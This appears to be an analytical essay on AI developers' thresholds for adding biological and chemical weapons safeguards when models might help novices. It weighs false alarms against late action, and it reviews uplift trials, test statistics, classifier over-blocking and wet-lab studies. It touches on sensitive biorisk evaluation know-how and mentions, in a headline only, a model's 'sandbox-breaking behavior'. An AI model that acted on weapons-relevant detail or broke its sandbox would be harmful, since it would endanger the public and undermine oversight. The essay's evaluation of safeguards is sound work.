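# When AI Weapons Safeguards Are Triggered Too Early: Weighing False Alarms About Novices Against Acting Too Late

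## What a novice trigger does and what counts as a false positive

A novice trigger is a rule under which an AI developer switches on stronger safeguards once one of its models might help people with only basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from scientific papers and textbooks, and the knowledge that helps a student rescue a failed experiment could also help someone who intends harm. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months (Anthropic, 2026). The principle is an if-then commitment, in which the developer brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

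Such a rule can trigger safeguards too early. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory skill (tacit knowledge), which people learn by practice and text conveys badly. If these requirements still stop a novice who has an excellent AI adviser, the safeguards prevent little harm, while biologists, doctors and students have their questions refused. If the requirements no longer stop the novice, a developer that waits for certainty will act too late.

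### From a test to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold, called CB-1, for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its equivalent "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with a baseline of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the same wording for its Tier 2. On paper Anthropic's threshold is stricter, since it includes deployment and catastrophic potential, so a model could cross OpenAI's first. Both thresholds concern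 what people could do with the model, whereas the quick tests measure what the model knows.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract from it. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as probing by human experts or a wet-lab trial (an experiment in which people do physical laboratory work with or without AI help). Company leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations. Once a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

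The procedure favours triggering safeguards when the evidence is unclear. Some tests can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not establish that a model has reached it. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out, and Anthropic has done the same. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biological tests that it can run quickly, and it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those passes do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and applies the safeguards anyway. A developer that strictly follows such a rule will sometimes trigger safeguards for a model with which no novice could do serious harm.

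In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He would rather they honour it. An if-then commitment is valuable because it is agreed beforehand, he argues, and people rushing towards a release will find reasons why a particular crossing should not count. He does not rule out relaxing a rule on good evidence, but he wants a higher bar for doing so, which means accepting some false alarms.

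Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. When the trigger fires, they add several other kinds of safeguards. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs in real time and block those they judge dangerous. After a block, the user may get a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Slower monitoring looks for misuse that the classifiers missed, and developers reward outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, which helps to repair them. Some users can get looser safeguards through verified access, where the developer has checked their identity, institution and purpose. Anthropic (2026) outlined an early form in which it would vet partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work.

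The developer also tightens security, because a thief who copies the model's weights (its numerical parameters) can run it without any classifier. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its model Claude Opus 4 included more than 100 security controls. Anthropic explained that one of them limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes files as large as the weights hard to steal. Finally, the developer can withhold the model or offer it only to selected users.

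### Why better information is not yet the ability to cause harm

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. OpenAI's threshold measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross it even if a rival's product already gives the same help.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes typical controlled trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. These trials measure uplift on a written plan, and Anthropic calls them imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill,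 access to materials and the persistence of the person trying.

An invented example shows how much can hang on what they leave out. Suppose that a weapon takes two steps, planning and bench work, and that both must succeed. The chance of the whole is then the product of the chances of the parts:

P(weapon) = P(planning succeeds) × P(bench work succeeds, given a sound plan)

Without the model, a novice has a 20% chance of succeeding at planning and a 1% chance at the bench, or 0.2% overall. With the model, the chance at planning rises to 80%, and if the bench step stays at 1%, the overall chance is 0.8%. A gain of 60 percentage points on the planning test therefore raises the overall chance by only 0.6 points, and even a perfect plan would raise it only to 1%. If the chance at the bench were 50%, the same help with planning would raise the overall chance from 10% to 40%. The chances of success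 at further steps, such as obtaining the materials, multiply in the same way.

The overall chance is still small, but it has quadrupled, which could matter if many people tried or if one success killed very many. The model may also help at the bench by diagnosing what went wrong. If that raised the chance of success at the bench step from 1% to 5%, the overall chance would be 4%, twenty times the starting point. Someone who can repeat the bench step twenty times, with an independent 1% chance each time, also has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Assuming independence is generous, though, because a person who fails for lack of skill will probably fail the same way on the next attempt. We can therefore conclude little from a high planning score until someone has a defensible estimate of the chance of success at the bench step.

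### The dispute over physical barriers

That number is disputed, and the case for a low one rests on what a novice cannot get from a chat window. An experienced biologist recognises slight visual cues in the timing of a reaction and knows the unwritten parts of a protocol. Anthropic acknowledges that it would worry less about AI help for inexperienced people if such barriers defeated any novice in a laboratory. OpenAI already gives physical barriers some weight for nuclear weapons, citing fissile material and specialised equipment, along with classified information, as obstacles to success. Someone who doubts the novice trigger can fairly ask why the difficulty of physical work in biology should not get similar weight.

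The other side answers that the biological barriers are lower and falling. Anthropic cites cheaper DNA and RNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily obtained molecular biology equipment as reasons why materials are less of a bottleneck than they were. An assistant that answers questions in real time might also pass on some of the know-how that manuals leave out. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* takes a middle position, that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier but not an absolute one. None of this shows that a novice could finish the work. Cheap kits make routine procedures easier, but the two sides disagree about whether and how far they help with building a weapon capable of mass casualties.

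Others would keep the safeguards even if the barriers hold today, because nobody can say how long they will. Anthropic has complained that wet-lab trials take so long that stronger models are out before the results are. That is a real difficulty, but discounting every reassuring trial as out of date could keep a trigger switched on indefinitely. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic itself found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model, which is far stronger than Opus 4, for such weapons.

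### Wrong about the model, or wrong about the request

A false trigger is a novice trigger that fires when novices still can't cause serious harm with the model's help. It is also an early trigger if later models do make such harm possible. A late trigger fires after novices can already cause serious harm with the model's help. Suppose a developer's trigger fires in January, but novices can't do serious harm with its models until September. The trigger was false when it fired and turned out to be early. Users put up with safeguards for eight months before they were needed, and the developer had those eight months to make them work. A trigger that fired in December would have been three months late.

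Triggering safeguards on a 10% chance of catastrophe may be the right decision, even though nine in ten such triggers will be false. Later events may not show whether a particular trigger was false, because we would expect a year without an attack if the safeguards worked, if novices could not have succeeded anyway, or if nobody tried.

A wrongful block is much smaller than a false trigger. It is a single harmless request that a safeguard refuses or diverts. Annoying refusals don't prove that a threshold was wrong, but people cite them as proof because both wrongful blocks and false triggers are commonly called false positives. When a safeguard blocks something, there are four possible combinations.

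| | The request was harmless | The request was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger was correct** | Wrongful block, a cost of a justified safeguard | The block may prevent serious harm |
| **The trigger was false** | Wrongful block, with little prevented harm to set against it | The classifier was right about the request, but a novice could not have carried the plan through |

Even a trigger based on a sound judgment about the model leads to wrongful blocks, mostly because dangerous requests are so rare. If ten of a million biology requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests. More than 99.9% of its blocks would be wrongful.

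Sorting requests is even harder in biology, because good and bad purposes can require the same work. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. It later retrained the classifier to draw the line between requests differently, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, though its view of what the model could do had not changed.

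### Which costs count against the trigger

A harm counts against a novice trigger only if it would have been avoided had the trigger not fired. Every later estimate of blocked research or delayed releases has to meet this test.

With Claude Opus 4, the burdens caused by the trigger can be separated fairly cleanly from those that would have existed anyway. Before that release, Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected their weights against opportunistic theft, and both measures would have stayed in place without the trigger. The trigger added new classifiers and tighter security. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, so the burdens they impose can be attributed to the trigger.

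Fable 5 is a much less clear example of a novice trigger, because Anthropic explained its broad biology blocks partly by the danger from sophisticated actors, including states with weapons programmes. Anthropic has a separate threshold for these actors, CB-2, which covers help towards novel weapons that normally need rare experts. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it was still somewhat unsure about novel weapons and kept the same biological safeguards. There would therefore still be a reason for much of the blocking even if someone proved that novices cannot make a weapon with these models.

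To use invented numbers again, suppose a model's safeguards block 100 harmless biology questions in a day. The model's basic training would have led it to refuse 20 of them anyway, and a separate safeguard against expert misuse would have stopped another 50. The novice trigger therefore caused only the other 30 blocks. Delays should be counted the same way. If biological classifiers hold up a release for two weeks, but cybersecurity tests would have held it up for three anyway, the trigger did not delay the release.

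The test can miss the harm done by overlapping rules. If the novice rule and the expert rule would each have blocked the same 50 questions, removing either rule alone frees none of them, so neither appears to do any harm. A decision about the two rules together has to consider what would happen if both were removed. The same test applies to benefits, so a dangerous request that the model's basic training would have stopped anyway doesn't count as a benefit of the trigger.

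## Checking why the threshold was declared crossed

A developer that announces safeguards against novices may have shown that novices can do dangerous work with its model, or may only have failed to show that they can't. Anthropic distinguishes these cases in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports its tests of the model. It calls a test "rule-out" if a poor score establishes that the model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" if a good score establishes that it is above. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because a rule-in test usually needs a trial with human participants and is much harder to run. A good score on a rule-out test only means that the developer can't use that test to clear the model.

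Under its policy at the time, Anthropic resolved such doubts in favour of safeguards. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that the higher standard applied both to models that had reached the threshold and to models it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. So in activating ASL-3, Anthropic did not claim to have found that novices can make weapons with Claude.

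### The wording that applied to Claude Opus 4

The 2025 threshold covered the same actor as today's CB-1, a person or group with a basic technical background, but the rest of its wording was looser. In the main text of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold concerns help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while a footnote has "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. This difference matters a good deal for false alarms, because a model that helps a novice obtain a weapon but not deploy it could meet the footnote's version but not the main text's.

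CB-1 is now worded with "and", requires serious potential for catastrophic damage, and leaves out the radiological and nuclear weapons that the 2025 threshold included. A model could therefore have crossed the 2025 threshold without crossing the present one. Companies also use different baselines. Anthropic measured Opus 4 against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline is 2021.

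### A planning trial too small for its own threshold

The evidence that came closest to the threshold was the trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without Claude. Anthropic hired outside participants through two contracting firms, put 8 to 10 of them in each group, and had specialists at the consultancy Deloitte grade the plans. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expresses the uplift as a ratio:

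uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it = 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It did rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, whose ratio was 1.70.

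The trial was much too small to tell an uplift of 2.5 from one of 2.8, so it is weak grounds for saying that Anthropic overrode its own test. Anthropic gives both averages with a margin of 13 percentage points either way and doesn't explain in the card what kind of margin it is. Even on the reading most favourable to the trial, that the margin describes the spread between individual participants, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.5 with nine people in each group. A true uplift of 2 or 3 would therefore easily fit the data. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the internet-only group did. If that group had averaged 20%, the other group's 63% would have given an uplift of 3.15, above the acceptable level, while an average of 30% would have given 2.1.

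The upper level is stranger, because five times 25% is 125%, which no plan can score if the scale stops at 100%. In *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a discussion of the release, a reply apparently from Anthropic's staff concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative upper level but did not define the term. If it means a score of 80%, only ten points on the graders' unpublished rubric, from 70% to 80%, separate acceptable risk from significant additional risk. That is a narrow band for such an important decision, and two or three unusually good or bad participants could move a group across it.

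Every participant in every group also had critical failures. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and similarly saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have prevented many actors from succeeding.

### What the other tests added

The remaining tests were cheaper and further from what a novice does. Their results point in several directions.

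| Test | Level that Anthropic set | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology design tasks | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% counts as evidence of a crossing | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology troubleshooting questions with images (VCT) | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | As good as experts or better on 27 | Better than experts on 17; the previous model managed 18 |
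| Four sets of general laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Only the result on the first design task is above a rule-in level, and it is the best of five attempts at work done on a computer. The troubleshooting test can't have decided anything, since the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also beaten the experts and Anthropic still released it under the lower standard. The weapons-knowledge score would support leaving the safeguards off, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. From these four tests alone, it would be hard to argue confidently for either answer.

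Anthropic says that after launching Sonnet 3.7, and before it had the results, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they might be required and to start finding their faults. These are good engineering reasons, and they would apply even if the model were harmless.

Anthropic openly called the step precautionary and provisional. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the journalist Billy Perrigo that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". Yet in the same interview (Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*), Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID. That claim rests on a risk model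 Anthropic has not published, and the company says in the system card that it is unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world.

### Weak evidence and a defensible decision

The most thorough outside review of this evidence is Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which covers the published biological evaluations of eight AI developers. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could develop bioweapons with a language model, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards.

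Both conclusions can be true because a low score on these tests is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. Models have now scored above the expert baseline on most public tests of this kind.

Epoch AI identifies two objections that the tests barely address: manual skill, which a written exam can't measure, and infrastructure, since a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg don't think either objection settles the matter. They point out that expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. They also criticize Anthropic for not publishing the grading rubric or the derivation of the 2.8 and 5 levels, which leaves outsiders to take the result on trust. Withholding some of this may keep dangerous information out of circulation, but the range of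 possible scores is hardly dangerous to know.

Anthropic's reason for not waiting for better evidence is that the closer a model comes to the threshold, the longer it takes to establish which side it is on. Suppose a laboratory trial takes nine months from design to result and a developer releases a stronger model every three months. A developer that waits for a positive result will have released three more models without the safeguards by the time it learns that the first one needed them. The safeguards would then have to work immediately, though nobody had tried them on real users.

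That is a strong argument for switching safeguards on while the evidence is unclear, but a much weaker one for leaving them on without ever running the trial, because the point of acting early was to gain time to find out. As a compromise, Epoch AI suggests that developers run laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for each release. Even these studies might mislead, because supplying a working laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, while a short study gives participants less time and less reason to persist than a real attacker would have.

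### OpenAI's precaution

OpenAI took the same step two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, describing this as a precaution. When it launched GPT-5 in August with the same designation, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had said something similar about Opus 4. Both companies named novices as the concern without claiming to have shown that their models could give them this help.

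Two rival companies reached the same answer about their own models, and their agreement is some evidence that the threshold was crossed, because each had a commercial reason to avoid extra restrictions. But both applied a standard under which doubt is enough, and the evidence behind their doubts overlaps. For instance, the major developers share the VCT troubleshooting questions through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If both companies see strong models pass the same ambiguous tests, both will fail to rule the threshold out, even if no novice could make progress in a laboratory.

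OpenAI also appears to have had less evidence from trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial for Anthropic and "None" for the other six, including OpenAI. The comparison isn't a complete history, since Epoch AI mentions a text-based trial that covered Meta's Llama 3. Epoch AI also counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini, the OpenAI models it reviewed from the months before ChatGPT agent.

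### How one determination covers the models that follow

A developer rarely repeats this exercise from the beginning, because once it has put a model under the safeguards, it does the same for later models that are at least as capable. In September 2025 Anthropic was still applying its strongest biological classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. By 2026 it was also treating Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, as having CB-1 capabilities.

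Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as passing because it is broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which the company had "conservatively treated" as passing. It ran automated tests on Opus 5 but no uplift trials or expert red-teaming (sessions in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model). It reasons that such expensive work is unlikely to change the risk assessment when a model does not push the frontier of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise describe those models as less capable than others.

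If Sonnet 4.6 can help a novice make a weapon, and Opus 5 is at least as good at giving that help, then Opus 5 can too. But if Anthropic merely couldn't rule this out for Sonnet 4.6, it follows only that the old evidence can't rule it out for Opus 5. The word "conservatively" is easy to lose as the argument is repeated for each new model, and after several generations an open question about Opus 4 can look like an established fact about every Claude model.

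The inference also depends on "more capable" meaning more capable of helping a novice, and Anthropic's own results are a reason to be careful about that assumption. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat the stronger Mythos 5 on many of the automated biology tests. Anthropic then had both models plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign, with a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs, and the other delivered none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Ranking these models by test score would have put them in the wrong order for practical work.

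An error in the first determination therefore spreads to every model that inherits it. Suppose the first determination had a 70% chance of being a false alarm, and five later models inherited it. The five later judgments add no new evidence about novices, so the chance that all six are wrong is still 70%, less any reduction because the later models are more capable. Treating the six judgments as independent would put that chance at only about 12% (0.7^6). If one of the later models does cross the threshold, the false trigger becomes an early one, and nobody notices because the safeguards are already on.

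Inheritance can also work in the other direction. If a convincing laboratory trial showed that novices gained nothing dangerous from the strongest current model, it would clear the weaker ones too, at least if the ranking of models holds for this kind of help. But a developer has little reason to pay for such a trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allows for less detailed analysis of whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place, because the overall risk assessment then depends less on the answer. That is sensible for assessing risk, but the answer still matters just as much to people whose harmless requests the safeguards block.

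### What the 2026 system cards add about novices

Mythos 5 did advance the frontier, so Anthropic tested it with people as well as with automated tasks. Even so, it said that the strong red-teaming results and the performance of earlier models that it hadn't ruled out as CB-1 would lead it to classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In 2025 Anthropic had at least presented Opus 4's status as still under evaluation, but a year later it presumed that a model had the status unless someone disproved it.

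Most of the human evidence comes from people with too much expertise to show whether the model helps novices. Anthropic had called the users in its 2025 planning trial novices, but in the main biological trial of Mythos 5, each of five teams had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls some of these participants "non-expert", which can only mean that they were not specialists in the particular weapon. Someone with an undergraduate science degree has far less training than the biologists and chemists in these trials. Anthropic also cites the model's ability to save "even domain experts substantial time", which is a real finding, but about experts.

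Some of the results are mildly reassuring about novices. Users got more out of the model the more expertise they had, its protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and every plan from the biological trial had critical gaps. But on a beneficial design task, two of three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists, so the model could evidently make up for some missing expertise. We can't tell from these trials whether it could do the same for someone who has never worked in a laboratory, because no such person took part. Anthropic also didn't physically test any of the biological designs.

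The evidence bears much more directly on CB-2. To cross that threshold, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team could then complete the whole process, from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5 and judged the model to be just short of it. The company said the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may well be right, but the change matters when comparing determinations, because the 2025 version covered substantial help to state programmes of moderate means, including help that greatly accelerated their existing work. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams.

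Anthropic added Fable's extra biology classifiers to reduce the CB-2 risk, and sending blocked requests to Opus 5 fits that purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Opus 5 answers when Fable 5.2, the latest public version, blocks a biology request, and Anthropic already guards Opus 5 with the ordinary CB-1 classifiers.

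Later public statements sound firmer than the system cards, which said "could not rule out". Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which says its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist malicious actors. But companies draft such filings to warn investors of anything that might go wrong. The quoted passage also doesn't mention novices, so it is compatible with the evidence about experts and adds no evidence about people with basic training.

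### Questions to put to any determination

- Whom does the developer say the model could help, and did anyone like that take part in the tests?
- Does the developer claim to have shown the capability, or to have been unable to rule it out?
- Could any result of the tests have led to the opposite decision, and were there enough participants to produce it?
- Did the developer compare the model with the internet, with the tools of some past year, or with what rivals already offer?
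- Did the evidence come from this model? If the model inherited its status, what was the evidence for the first one, and has the wording of the threshold changed since?
- What finding would lead the developer to loosen the safeguards, and is anybody doing the work that could produce it?

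## Testing whether materials, equipment and hands-on skill still stop novices

The most direct way to check a novice trigger is to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them a model and compare how many in each half finish the work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest experiment of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could search the web but had no AI tools. The 77 in the model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. One of these was Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 protections about a month earlier.

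### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants resembled the people CB-1 describes much more than the biologists and chemists with doctorates who tested Mythos 5 did. Most were undergraduates, about half came from a biological field, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. They worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for up to 156 hours per person. Staff taught them safety and told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

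The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three.

| Task | Successes in the internet group (of 76) | Successes in the model group (of 77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
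|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio above 1 favours the model group. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Still, the model group did better at four of the five tasks. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached that step.

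The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. This difference deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers compared several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because leaving out people who stopped attending can unbalance two groups that were similar at the start.

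### Reading four successes against five

A null result like this one gives no good reason to reject the idea that models make no difference, but it is easily mistaken for a good reason to accept that idea. Nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, and if two more people in the model group had completed them, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the core tasks, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the low end, models would cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them, perhaps because novices follow confident but wrong advice. At the high end, models would make success more than two and a half times as common. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the results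 don't rule out a relative effect that large.

The trial is much more informative about the absolute difference between the groups than about the ratio. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group, and the planned rise of 21.6 points is far outside it. If a hundred novices like these had a stocked laboratory for eight weeks, models would probably add no more than about seven successes. The absolute difference is more useful for a decision about safeguards, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. In a harder setting, where almost everybody fails without a model, the same ratio would produce an even smaller difference.

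The trial was also likely to miss moderate effects. Doubling the internet group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) would raise its success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that size, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

How much the result should change a decision-maker's mind depends on what they believed before. Someone might have thought it equally likely that models make no difference and that they double the odds of success. Nine successes would split four to the model group and five to the internet group about 25% of the time if models make no difference, and about 11% of the time if they double the odds. That person should therefore lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 30%, which is a real change but too small to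 rely on heavily.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis after the fact that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, about a quarter fewer people would succeed with models than without, and at the high end, more than two and a half times as many would. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at all. It is easier to bias an analysis, even unintentionally, when it is chosen after the results are in than when it is fixed beforehand, but the other versions the researchers tried gave similar pooled estimates.

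The same analysis estimates a 1.32-fold uplift for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is less than half the nearly threefold uplift you would get by multiplying the per-task figure of 1.42 across the three tasks. One likely reason is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next, so success on each task isn't independent of success on the others.

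For models of Opus 4's generation, this evidence makes a false trigger more likely than a correct one. People with roughly the right background had the model, a laboratory and the materials, and about 95% of them still didn't finish a simplified, harmless version of the work. But five people in the internet group did finish it, so the trial doesn't show that novices always fail in the lab. It is more reassuring that mid-2025 models added few successes, if any.

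### Why gains on a screen may not reach the bench

Models from the same period helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard questions and design problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the coding and design tasks, usually one each.

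Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as 4.16 times the accuracy of the controls, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Even the low end of the interval is well above 1. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four test sets that experts had also taken.

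A comparison in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports the same conclusion. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. The Institute graded the protocols against a rubric and checked only selected ones in a laboratory, so the figure measures what people could write.

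News reports can make such figures sound larger. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described an odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely". If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, that ratio would mean 54% of the model group had, which is 2.7 times the share.

The correction explains only a small part of the gap between results on screen and results in the lab. A larger part comes from how well novices can use the models. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than novices did with them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Lab work also demands more of novices than test questions, which are already written in the right technical terms. When an experiment fails, a novice has to notice what went wrong, describe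 it and recognise a bad answer. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model.

Some of the gain on tests may come from finding information faster. In one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper that described the method. Having a model then gave no advantage, as people without one scored 58% and people with one scored 53%. If this pattern holds generally, models help most when the right information is hard to find. But this one task is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions and the models refused some requests.

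Laboratory work can also fail because of mistakes that a written test can't detect, such as contaminating cells or misjudging whether they are healthy. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn to avoid these mistakes better from demonstrations than from text. Both groups in their trial considered YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model group became less convinced that models helped them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

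Zhang and colleagues write that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their participants did no physical work. They call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question.

The only other wet-lab trial with published counts is very small. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an older model than those in Active Site's trial. One person in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group completed the work on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. A final check found the protein in samples from two people in the internet-only group and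 three in the ChatGPT group.

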